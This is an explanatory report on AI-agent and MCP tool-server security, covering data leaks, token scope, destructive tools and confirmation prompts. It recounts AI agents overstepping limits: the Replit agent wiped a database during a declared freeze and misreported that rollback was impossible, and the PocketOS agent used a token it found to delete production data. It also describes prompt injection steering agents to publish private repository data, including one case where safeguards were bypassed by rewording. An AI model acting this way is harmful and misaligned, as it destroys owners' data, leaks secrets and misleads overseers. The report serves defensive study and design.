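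Asana took the server offline as soon as it discovered the bug, then fixed the code. It notified customers on 16 June and offered them logs of their users' MCP activity. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, reports that the feature was off until 17 June and that Asana reset every connection, so each customer had to reconnect by hand. The reset let customers decide whether they still wanted the feature.

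UpGuard commended Asana's openness. Asana shut the server down quickly, but customers waited twelve days for the notice, which asked them to review what they had received through the server and "immediately delete any data that does not belong to your organization". That is difficult once an assistant has summarized the data. Another organization's task list may have become one sentence in a weekly report that doesn't name the company. SANS therefore advised administrators to check AI-generated summaries and answers as well as logs.

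The cause isn't public. Asana described "a flaw in the implementation of our Model Context Protocol feature" in its report to investors for the quarter ending in July 2025, but didn't explain the flaw. It promised customers a fuller account if they requested one. A SANS commentator blamed incomplete enforcement of access controls, which could describe many different mistakes.

### Keeping customers apart on a shared server

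A tool server on a laptop usually has one user, so it can't send a result to the wrong person. A server like Asana's handles many customers in the same program, often at the same time, so it has to keep track of whose data it is handling throughout each call.

Like the order-status tool in the invented shop, such a server should take the customer's identity from the login and query only that customer's data. It then has to return the result to the caller who asked. If it can't identify the customer, it should refuse the call, because falling back on the last credential that worked could open another customer's account.

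Stored copies of responses are easy to overlook as a source of leaks. Suppose a bakery and a law firm use the same server, and the bakery's agent asks for all overdue tasks. To save time, the server keeps the answer for five minutes and files it under only the words of the request. A minute later, the law firm's agent makes the same request and receives the bakery's tasks, even though both logins were valid and the original database query was correct.

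The server should have stored the answer by customer and user as well as by request. The user matters because two colleagues may have different permissions. This makes stored copies less useful, since 100 people who make the same request now need 100 separate answers. Where speed matters, a server can still share copies of material that is the same for everyone, such as help pages.

Even MCP's official software kit for building servers in TypeScript has had a fault of this kind, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026). If a developer used the same server and connection objects for several clients, one client could receive another's response. The flaw affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 and had a severity of 7.1 out of 10.

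A developer testing the server alone would not have seen the problem, because it required at least two clients. GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), a copy of the kit's security notice, explains that the repaired version stops with an error if a developer reuses the objects unsafely. Some servers that had seemed to work will therefore fail after the update, until their developers create separate objects for each connection. These failures are inconvenient but much easier to notice than an occasional answer sent to the wrong company.

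OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), published in July, disclosed a different weakness in the Python kit. The kit could treat a series of calls as one session, which it recognised by an identifier alone. It checked that a caller had logged in, but not that the same caller had started the session. The identifiers were random, so an intruder would have needed to find one, for example in a log.

Version 1.27.2 of the Python kit records who created each session. But when many people connect through one gateway, the kit treats them all as the same caller unless the server also records the individual user. Developers of such servers have to make sure their login check supplies the user's identity.

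### Tools that hand back keys

Some tools return credentials to anyone who is allowed to call them. Wiz found two clear cases during its scan of exposed servers. One tool fetched the logs of small programs running in Amazon's cloud, and the logs contained those programs' environment variables, including keys to other services. Another tool's response included a database connection string, the text a program uses to reach a database, with the login details in it.

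The log tool returned log entries, as its developer intended. The mistake was letting keys into the logs, perhaps to help with debugging. Requiring a login on the tool server would have kept Wiz out, but the company's own agents would still have received the keys.

A leaked connection string can also let someone bypass the tool server's other protections, such as a read-only mode, a row limit or a confirmation form, by connecting to the database directly. Only the database's own permissions and network restrictions would still apply.

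Tools can also return secrets from settings files. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that many tool servers need long-lived keys because the services behind them don't support OAuth. The servers often get these keys from a configuration file that the host application manages. Trail of Bits saw this with the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. If an agent also has a tool that can read any of its user's files, one careless call could return the keys for several other servers.

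### How often secrets reach a tool's result

The largest measurement comes from *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote a program that reads a server's source code and traces sensitive values from where they enter to where they could leave. It flagged 1,317 of 10,655 MCP servers, or 12.4 percent.

| What the program found | Servers |
|---|---|
| Code that prints or logs passwords, keys or tokens | 1,110 |
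| Code that prints or logs personal details | 628 |
| Secrets written into the code | 293 |
| Sensitive values that flow into a tool result or an outgoing request | 43 |
| Code that reads a sensitive file | 18 |
| Contents of a sensitive file that flow into a tool result or an outgoing request | 10 |

A server can appear in more than one row. The paper emphasises that secrets can reach a model simply because a tool returns them, but its figures mostly show secrets reaching logs. At most 53 servers, about 0.5 percent, had a traced path from a secret or sensitive file to a tool result or outgoing request.

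Some of those paths may be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a server puts its Brave search key in the header of an outgoing request. Services commonly expect keys there, so this is hard to call a leak unless the request goes to the wrong place.

The program may also have missed leaks, because it recognises many secrets by the names that programmers give them, such as "password" or "api_key". A tool that returns another program's log might label the contents "text", and the program would probably miss any keys inside. Yan and colleagues checked 200 flagged servers by hand and confirmed leaks in 192, which suggests few false alarms by their definition. They also reported no missed leaks, but they couldn't have found those by checking only flagged servers.

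The 1,110 servers that print or log credentials still matter for tool responses, because a tool that reads logs can return those credentials to an agent. Without such a tool, a secret in a local log is exposed only to people and programs with access to that log.

The study doesn't measure two other kinds of response that return too much. Code that returns a whole customer record may be correct for one task and excessive for another, so a program can't classify it without knowing the task. Mix-ups between customers' data, such as Asana's, depend on who calls the server while it is running.

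### Why a leak spreads further through an agent

An ordinary program that needs a customer's name might request the whole record, use the name and ignore the rest. That is wasteful, and the unused fields may end up in a log, but the program won't use them for anything else. An agent's model normally reads the whole result, so it might mention a home address in a reply to someone who asked only about a delivery date.

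Unless the model runs on the user's own machine, the result also goes to the company that hosts the model. Yan and colleagues warn that the host may log or store such values. How long it keeps them depends on the provider and the contract. If the result contained a key, the owner has to replace that key, because deleting the conversation doesn't guarantee that every copy is gone.

An agent can also pass the data to its next tool. *AgentRaft* (2026), a paper on detecting this problem, describes an agent that reads a file, picks out what seems relevant and sends it by email. The user may have wanted to share only one paragraph, but the agent also includes private details from the next. This can happen without an attacker if the model misjudges which parts of a long result belong in the message.

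The result may also contain planted instructions, a risk that *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes. If an order lookup also returns the customer's delivery notes, any customer can write instructions there for the agent to read. Leaving out the notes reduces both the private data and the untrusted content that reach the agent, which are two of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

### Returning less, and what it costs

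The simplest solution is to list the fields a tool may return. Suppose a shop's customer records have 30 fields and a support tool needs 4 of them. A search that finds 100 customers then returns 400 values instead of 3,000. As with SQL functions, an allowlist is safer than a denylist because it leaves out any field the shop adds later, such as customers' dates of birth.

Limiting the fields makes the tool less flexible. When a new task needs a fifth field, a developer has to change the tool, and a frustrated team may be tempted to return everything again. But shorter results cost less to process and give the model less irrelevant text to misread.

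A row limit caps the damage from one broad request, but it can also cause an agent to give wrong answers. If an agent asks for late orders and the tool stops at 100 rows, the agent may report that exactly 100 orders are late. The tool should indicate that the list is incomplete and, if the caller is allowed to know it, include the full total. For questions about totals, it is better to have the database count the rows and return one number.

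Row limits do little to stop a persistent caller, who can ask for the next 100 rows. Limiting the total a caller can fetch in an hour helps more, but it will sometimes interrupt an honest analyst running a large job.

*Masking* replaces all or part of a sensitive value, so that a card number appears as its last four digits. It works well when the server knows which field holds the card number. It is less reliable in logs and other free text, where the server has to search for anything that looks like a secret. Yan and colleagues had to stop their program from flagging variables such as "tokens_used", which counts the pieces of text a model has processed and is unrelated to login tokens. A strict masking filter can likewise hide harmless values the agent needs, but loosening it too far risks missing unfamiliar kinds of keys.

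For that reason, masking is a poor substitute for keeping keys out of logs, but it is a useful backup, especially for old logs that nobody has time to clean.

None of these measures would have fixed Asana's bug, because a short, masked list of tasks is still a leak if it goes to the wrong organisation.

### How much detail an agent needs from an error

Error messages are easy to forget because developers write them for their own use. When a database query fails, the error message may contain the query, the table names and the server's location. If the tool doesn't catch the message, it can go straight to the model. Even table names can be sensitive, as with the descriptions that Alibaba's server gave to callers who had not logged in.

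A common fix is to return a short code and a plain sentence, and keep the full details in a private log. One objection is that agents need detail to recover, since an agent that sees only "error 12" may give up or keep trying the same thing.

The objection is right about errors in the agent's own request. The agent can use "The date must be in the form 2026-12-05" to fix the problem, and the message reveals nothing private. "You do not have permission to delete this file" is also helpful, because the agent can learn from it that rewording the request won't work. But if the database is down, knowing its address or the name of its administrator's account won't help the agent repair it. The agent needs to know only whether to wait, try again or tell the user.

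The fixes to MCP's two software kits show that the right amount of detail in an error message depends on who will read it. The TypeScript kit now gives developers a specific error that explains how to correct their code. When a caller tries to use somebody else's session, the Python kit returns the same "not found" response as it does for a session that doesn't exist, so the caller can't learn whether the identifier was real. This can confuse an honest user whose login has changed, but starting a new session should fix it.

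Programming agents are the hardest case because an agent repairing a failing server may need the complete error, including file names and the sequence of functions that led to the failure. As with open-ended SQL, a developer can allow this fairly safely on a test copy. If the fault appears only in the live system, the developer can remove customers' details and any keys from the relevant log entry before giving it to the agent. This takes a few minutes each time, so it is less convenient than a tool that returns the whole log.

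## One token for public and private data: the GitHub demonstration

Asana's server returned data from the wrong organisation because of a bug. A tool whose code works correctly can also reach the wrong data if nobody has decided which data it should reach. Suppose a tool named "delete_records" takes a customer's number and runs with a key that gives access to both a test database and the live one. Neither the model nor a person asked to approve the call can tell which database the tool will delete the records from.

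A tool has *ambiguous scope* when its name, parameters and credential don't make clear whose data a call affects, or whether it affects the test or live environment. Builders often end up with this design because one broad credential works for every task. In May 2025 the Zurich company Invariant Labs showed how an agent with such a credential could publish its owner's private files on GitHub.

### The demonstration

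GitHub stores each project's code in a *repository*, which can be public or private. On a public repository, anyone with an account can file an *issue*, such as a bug report, and anyone can read the *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to the code. GitHub's own MCP server lets an agent read and write repositories, issues and pull requests.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration account with one public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal projects and information. The researchers filed an issue containing planted text in the game's repository. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked an agent in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, to look at the game's open issues.

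The agent read the planted text and followed it. It opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the game's repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the name of a private project, the owner's salary, and the owner's plan to move to South America.

The researchers used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, and reported that fairly simple planted text was enough to steer it. They also reported that many off-the-shelf detectors missed the attack.

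Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner might have wondered why the agent needed access to a private repository to answer a question about a game. But Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

### Why it matters that GitHub permitted every call

The agent read an issue in a public repository, read files in private ones and opened a pull request in the public one. It was allowed to do all of this because it used the owner's token. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the demonstration exploited no bug in the server, which could access private data because it worked through the user's account.

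The fault was that the token's permissions covered every call, but the token contained no record that the task concerned only the game. GitHub checked whether the account could read one repository and write to another, but not whether text from the first could go into the second.

A developer knows not to copy a salary from a private file to a public page, but planted text can get a model to do it anyway. The token's permissions are then the only limit on what the model can do.

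A stronger login would therefore have changed nothing. A list of approved tools would not have helped either, because the agent used only tools the user had approved, as akhilesharora points out in *Exfil through an approved tool*. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server, and that whoever sets up the agent has to limit what the agent can do.

### A token broader than its task

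GitHub offers two kinds of personal access token, which a program can use in place of a password. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the older "classic" kind gives access to all the repositories in the user's personal account and in every organisation the user can access. A "fine-grained" token works only for repositories owned by a single user or organisation, and can be limited to specific repositories and actions. GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens two and a half years before the demonstration, so a user could have used one to prevent the leak.

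Classic tokens do have scopes, but these can look narrower than they are. In the server's June 2026 documentation, GitHub (2026) advises users to grant only the necessary permissions and lists "repo" first. It lists the same scope as required for reading an issue, merging a pull request and deleting a file. A user who grants a classic token only "repo" so that an agent can read bug reports also lets the agent delete files in every repository where the user can.

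Imagine a developer who owns 30 repositories, one of them public, and wants an agent to sort the public project's bug reports.

| What the agent can reach | Account-wide token with the "repo" scope | Fine-grained token for the public repository |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's repositories it can read | 30 | 1 |
| Private repositories it could leak | 29 | 0 |
| The developer's repositories it can change | 30 | 1, or none if the token only permits reading |

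The task doesn't require any of the 29 private repositories, so the narrow token can block access to them without hindering the work. A fooled agent could still close genuine bug reports or, if the token permits it, damage the game's code. The developer can prevent damage to the code by giving the token access to issues but not permission to change code.

The developer could get most of this benefit with two tokens instead of 30, one for the public repository and one for the 29 private ones. This would keep strangers' bug reports away from private code, provided the developer never gives both tokens to the same agent. An agent with both could read private code with one and publish it with the other, just as it could with a single broad token.

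Narrow tokens also limit what a thief can reach. *wfx-loot* (Bailey, 2026) describes an attack that began on 10 November 2026 and used stolen GitHub tokens to look for every repository the attacker could write to. The security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 probed repositories, or about 13 per account. With one single-repository token from each account, the attacker could have probed at most 4,837. The attack did not depend on fooling an agent, but a thief could use an agent's token in the same way. An over-broad token also contributed to the data deletion at the software company PocketOS.

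### A missing parameter that means everything

A tool's parameters can create the same ambiguity. Most tools in GitHub's server require the names of a repository and its owner, so a model can't read or delete a file without specifying the repository. For some other tools the names are optional, and a call that omits them isn't limited to one repository.

One tool marks notifications as read for a single repository if the model supplies one, and for the whole account otherwise. If the model omits the parameter, the tool returns no error, and the developer in the example might miss messages about 29 other projects. The issue search tool also looks beyond one repository unless the caller specifies one. On Supabase's hosted server, a connection that doesn't specify a project can reach all of them.

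One reason for such defaults is that people searching a website often want results from everywhere. Another is that each required parameter gives the model something else to get wrong. But when a value is missing, the server has no way to determine whether the user wants everything or the model omitted it by mistake.

When a caller omits a parameter, returning an error or defaulting to the option that exposes the least is safer. For example, GitHub's tool for creating a repository makes it private unless the caller asks for a public one. The server could also require an explicit value such as "all" to clear every notification, which a person approving the call could see.

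A model can still guess the value of a required parameter. The description of one tool on GitHub's hosted server allows the model to guess the repository's name but includes an instruction to confirm the guess with the user. That instruction is sensible, but it works only if the model follows it. A token restricted to one repository would limit the harm from a wrong guess, because GitHub would reject changes to any other repository.

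### A server that can't tell whom it is acting for

The third kind of ambiguity arises on shared tool servers. Suppose 200 employees search their company's file store through one server, which has a single stored credential that opens every file. The file store receives every request from the same account, so it can't give a trainee less access than a director, and its log shows only the server's name, not which employee made each request.

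In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) notes that different organisations may run the programs between a user and the service behind a tool server. The user's identity can disappear wherever one of these programs starts using its own credential.

As a shortcut, a developer might have the server forward the employee's token to another service. Model Context Protocol's security guidance calls this *token passthrough* when the server doesn't first check that the token was issued for that server. The design appears to solve the identity problem because the file store receives the employee's token, and the developer has no second credential to manage.

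A token is meant for a particular service, called its *audience*. The Agentic AI Foundation compares the authorization server to a passport office and the tool server to a bouncer. A server that uses passthrough is like a bouncer who admits anyone with a genuine document without checking what it is for. If a thief steals an employee's token for the company calendar, the tool server may accept it too, and so may other services that make the same mistake.

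Passthrough can also leave a token unchecked, because the tool server and the file store behind it may each rely on the other to check it. Per-caller request limits can fail because they depend on knowing which program is calling. The file store's log may also show a different identity from the server that sent the request, which makes an intruder's path harder to trace after an incident.

For these reasons, MCP forbids token passthrough. Under the July 2026 version, a server must verify that every token it receives was issued specifically for its use (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

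The safe arrangement uses two tokens. The employee's client presents one issued for the tool server, and the server uses another, issued for the file store on behalf of the same employee. The file store can then apply that employee's permissions. This takes more work because the server has to obtain and protect up to 200 separate tokens. Returning to one powerful credential avoids that work and complies with the ban on passthrough, but the file store again can't distinguish the trainee from the director.

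Even with two tokens, an outside service may be unable to distinguish between the programs that reach it through a tool server, because the server often registers once and uses the same registration for all its clients. After a user approves the server for one client, the service may store that approval and skip the consent prompt when an unfamiliar client requests access. MCP's guidance therefore requires such servers to ask for consent themselves, separately for each client, and to show the client's name and the permissions it requests.

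None of these measures would have prevented the leak in Invariant Labs' demonstration, where the server acted for the right person but used a token that granted too much access.

### What GitHub has added

The blogger akhilesharora found no reply from GitHub to the demonstration, though GitHub may have replied privately. The blogger also reported that a user's account of reproducing the demonstration in August 2025 went stale without an official answer. GitHub has since added several protections to its server, some of which directly address this kind of leak.

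| Protection | What it does | Would it have stopped the leak? | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scanning | Blocks keys and passwords in calls that involve public repositories | No, a salary is not a key | Yes |
| Text cleaning | Removes invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests | Probably not, because it leaves visible text in place | Yes |
| Lockdown mode | Withholds outsiders' text in public repositories | Yes, by withholding the planted issue | No |
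| Read-only mode | Removes every tool that makes changes | Yes, by removing the tool that published the data | No |

GitHub (2025) announced the scanning in August, less than three months after the demonstration. The scanning stops an important kind of leak, since a stolen key can give access to other systems, but it can't recognise a private plan written in ordinary words. According to GitHub's documentation, a user with write permission can also override a block.

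GitHub (2025) followed with lockdown mode and text cleaning in December. In lockdown mode, the server checks whether the author of an issue or comment has permission to change the repository's code, and withholds the text if not. This would have blocked the planted issue, but it also blocks every genuine bug report from people without that permission. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes an earlier proposal for such a filter as "interesting but crude" because it would hide many useful contributions. Lockdown mode suits an agent that works on the maintainers' own plans, but it defeats the purpose of one that sorts bug reports from the public.

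GitHub's read-only mode is harder to bypass than the SQL versions that researchers got around. Its server offers a fixed list of named tools and leaves out those that write, so it doesn't have to work out whether a query would write data. As with Supabase's read-only mode, the agent could still use another server's tools to leak what it reads.

The December release also let users of the hosted server load individual tools. Previously, someone who only wanted to read files and pull requests had to load two groups containing 27 tools. GitHub promoted the change mainly as a way to shorten the text the model has to read, by roughly 60 to 90 percent when users load three to ten popular tools instead of the default groups. It is also a security measure, but it limits only the kinds of action an agent can take, not the repositories it can reach. With an account-wide token, a single file-reading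 tool can open files in all 30 repositories.

In January 2026, GitHub began to hide tools that a classic token has no scope to use (GitHub, 2026). This prevents failed calls, but it can't narrow a broad scope. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub refuses any call the token doesn't permit.

Users who choose the hosted server can log in through a browser instead of creating a token. GitHub's guide describes this as signing in once with "scopes handled for you". This removes the risk of losing a token, but also the step where the user would have decided which repositories the agent needs.

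### The same leak in GitHub's own agent

The pattern appeared again in July 2026 in Agentic Workflows, a GitHub feature that runs an agent when something happens in a repository. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma Security extracted private data by posting a single issue in a public repository.

The workflow was meant to read new issues and reply with a comment, but it could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi writes in *GitLost* that GitHub had safeguards against this kind of leak, and that the researchers got past them by rewording their text. The agent then posted the contents of a private file as a public comment. If it had been able to read only the public repository, it could not have posted the private file, however the attacker worded the issue.

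GitHub made the feature generally available that autumn. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes read-only defaults and separate permissions for the jobs that write, but notes that the protection depends on how each workflow is configured. A read-only default doesn't address the problem in Noma's demonstration, where the excess permission was read access.

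### What narrow scope costs

If the developer with 30 repositories made a separate 30-day token for each, one would expire every day on average. GitHub also limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens. In an organisation that requires approval, a new token can read only public material until an administrator accepts it, so an agent might wait a day to start a ten-minute task.

A fine-grained token can't cover several organisations at once, and its owner can't use it to contribute to a public repository where they aren't a member. Volunteers who fix other people's open-source projects therefore need a classic token, which also gives access to their own private repositories if they grant it the "repo" scope. These volunteers would benefit most from a narrow token because they read a lot of text by strangers.

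Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, argued that token permissions are often too rigid and proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. The agent could work on any of the 30 repositories, but once it had opened the game, it could not open a private project until the user started a new session. This rule needs no new tokens. However, it blocks legitimate tasks that involve two repositories, such as updating a library and the app that uses it, and it works only if each call specifies its repository.

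Another compromise is to let an agent request permissions gradually, as MCP has allowed since November 2025. MCP's guidance recommends grouping closely related permissions to reduce the number of requests. Each request then concerns a new kind of access, so the user has a better reason to read it than to read yet another routine confirmation.

But the permissions accumulate, because clients following the July 2026 version keep the scopes they already requested when they ask for another, so that a long job doesn't lose access halfway through. An agent that begins with public bug reports and later receives access to private code ends up with both, as in the demonstration. Starting a new session with a separate token for the private work would avoid this, but would require another login.

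Broad tokens cause interruptions as well. MCP's guidance warns that people decline consent forms with long lists of permissions, and that revoking a token used for everything stops all the work that depends on it. A narrow token can also reduce approvals, because a user whose token can only read one public repository can choose "Always Allow" at little risk.

The case for limiting a token to the repositories it needs is strongest when an agent reads text from strangers, because a few minutes of setup protects every private repository from anything they write. For an agent that works only on private code by trusted colleagues, a token covering several repositories may be a reasonable convenience, if its owner accepts that a thief or a mistaken model could reach all of them.

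## Deletion without confirmation: Replit and PocketOS

A broad token is dangerous even when no attacker steals it or plants instructions for the agent, because the agent can use it to destroy its owner's data by mistake. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the live databases of two businesses. Both agents were working for legitimate users, and nobody had tampered with their instructions. Neither agent needed a person's approval before deleting the data.

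### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the conversation

Replit lets people build and host apps by describing them to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in business software, spent nine days building an app this way. Lemkin had declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without permission. According to SaaStr's account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters.

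The agent wiped the live database anyway, including 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin asked why, the agent said it had panicked after its queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the agent produced it afterwards and its other statements were unreliable. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible.

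Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. A user who trusted the agent could have given up on data that was still recoverable.

SaaStr considers the biggest problem to be that the app used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had assumed were separate. The platform also had no way to enforce a freeze, so only the warnings in the chat protected the data.

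Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, NDTV reports. Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases, and worked on a mode that lets users plan with the agent but prevents it from changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

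According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but has access only to a read-only copy of the production one. Changes to the development database's structure still reach production when the owner publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. The owner has to review these carefully, because if a column has been renamed and the owner doesn't confirm that it is the same column, its data is lost.

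### PocketOS: a separate environment and a token that crossed it

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Unlike Lemkin's app, it had a staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging. Crane, the company's founder, describes what followed in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

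The agent found that a credential didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway gave its own version of events a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). In both versions, the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and sent the deletion request directly to Railway's API. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab confirms that it was an account token, the broadest kind, which gives access to everything in the account.

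Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited access. Abdelwahab replied that users could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have protected the live data, but the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not which actions it allows. A token for managing the live site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the site's database.

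Neither account describes a confirmation step. Railway's API carried out authenticated deletions immediately, with no undo, although the company's website delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. People who wrote scripts for the API had normally decided in advance what to delete, but an agent with the same token could decide during the task.

After the deletion, PocketOS could no longer see the volume's backups either. Crane cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

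Crane's post, written more than 30 hours after the deletion, describes the data as gone. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and on 27 April Crane announced that the company had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back. PocketOS still lost the weekend, and it had not known whether the data could be recovered.

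Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours too, and delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the server can't limit an agent that has broader access to the same system by another route. The PocketOS agent had such access through a command line and a token it found in a file.

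### Why an instruction is not a limit

PocketOS had also given its agent safety rules, and Cursor had rules against destructive commands. Crane concluded, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A system prompt is the standing text that a model reads before the user's request. It makes some actions less likely but, like a tool's description, never reaches the system that checks the credential.

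An agent that follows a rule 999 times out of 1,000 will still break it about once a month if it faces the relevant choice 1,000 times a month. A credential without delete permission blocks every deletion the agent attempts with it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that harmed or exposed files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 56 reports, the model failed to follow instructions. It ignored them in 38, and in 28 the program running the model had dropped them while shortening a long conversation. Some reports involved both. A better model wouldn't solve the second problem, because the instructions would still be missing from the text it reads.

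Among the reports where the outcome was known, 40 percent involved data or secrets that the owner could not fully recover. These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than an ordinary working day.

Refusing a single action also doesn't always prevent its outcome. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. This is useful if the agent can finish its task without a sensitive file, but less so if the user objected to what the agent was trying to do. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, rules for an agent's file tools didn't cover its command line, which could do the same things.

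### Labels that the server writes

MCP lets developers warn about destructive tools through *tool annotations*, short labels that a server attaches to describe how a tool behaves. The `readOnlyHint` annotation indicates whether a tool leaves its environment unchanged, and `destructiveHint` indicates whether a tool's changes may destroy things rather than only add them.

If a server supplies no labels, a client should assume by default that the tool can make changes and that those changes may be destructive. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), hosts most commonly use the labels to run read-only tools immediately and show a confirmation dialog before destructive ones.

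But the labels are only hints. The server's developer writes them, and the protocol doesn't check them against the code. A malicious developer can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files, and an honest one can make a mistake or forget to update a label after adding a feature. The standard therefore requires clients to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

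While MCP's maintainers were reviewing the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". The maintainers compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give the annotations. They now advise using annotations to improve what users see and relying on firm controls, such as sandboxes, for safety.

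An annotation also describes a whole tool, not a particular call. A tool that can run any SQL statement should be labeled destructive because it can delete a table, but a host that relies on the label will then ask for confirmation of even harmless lookups. Supabase's confirmation form avoids this by examining each SQL statement.

### Each side leaves the question to the other

Either the host or the server can give a person the chance to stop a destructive call. The host can show a prompt before it sends the call, or the server can send back a question for the host to display, which MCP calls *elicitation*. The standard doesn't specify which of them should ask.

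Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, measured both sides. They took 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry: the 200 most popular eligible ones and 800 chosen at random. A program flagged tools that looked destructive, and two AI models independently classified a sample of 366, with a third settling disagreements. The models judged 269 tools destructive, a category that included sending messages and moving money as well as deleting data. Two people checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58.

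The team then used a fuller check of 40 repositories to correct for tools the program had missed.

| What the server does before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't display the question | 0.2% |
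| Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

About 90 percent of destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server (margin of error 82 to 95 percent). A confirmation that the model can supply is usually a parameter, such as "confirm", that the model sets to true. In one set of tests, a model did this on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for confirmation and without checking with the user. The user had requested the deletion, so no harm followed, but the parameter hadn't made a person confirm it.

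Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts, including 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary tool call, including all 16 kits and 16 of the applications. Seven showed an approval prompt, one relied on the annotations, and one used a language model to judge the call.

When the team paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each application, 60.7 percent of the pairs required no human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5 percent, so the figure depends heavily on which applications the team included. It also counts every pair equally, however many people use it, and describes default settings that careful owners may have changed.

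Developers of tool servers and developers of the clients that call them often expect each other to ask the user for confirmation. One MCP server for mapping software skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". But the makers of development kits leave approval to whoever builds an application with them.

The study suggests that changing the hosts would help most. If every host asked for approval before running any tool that wasn't labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs with unapproved calls would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. If every host could display servers' approval requests, the share would fall only to 56.7 percent, because so few servers send them. If every server refused calls when it couldn't request approval, there would be no unapproved calls, but destructive tools would be blocked in 71 percent of the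 pairs. Servers would also refuse some calls that the user had already approved in the host, because they can't detect that approval.

The stricter host setting would also show users more unnecessary prompts. For tools in the flagged sample that turned out to be harmless, the share of pairs that trigger a prompt would rise from 32.5 percent to 82.6 percent.

### People stop reading the prompts

The main objection to confirmation is that people approve repeated requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

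A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real owner. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic alternative to these prompts. But other research supports the same conclusion. Of 16 people in the user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code written by agents and found that the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience. Reviewing finished code differs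 from approving a command, though it may become a habit in a similar way.

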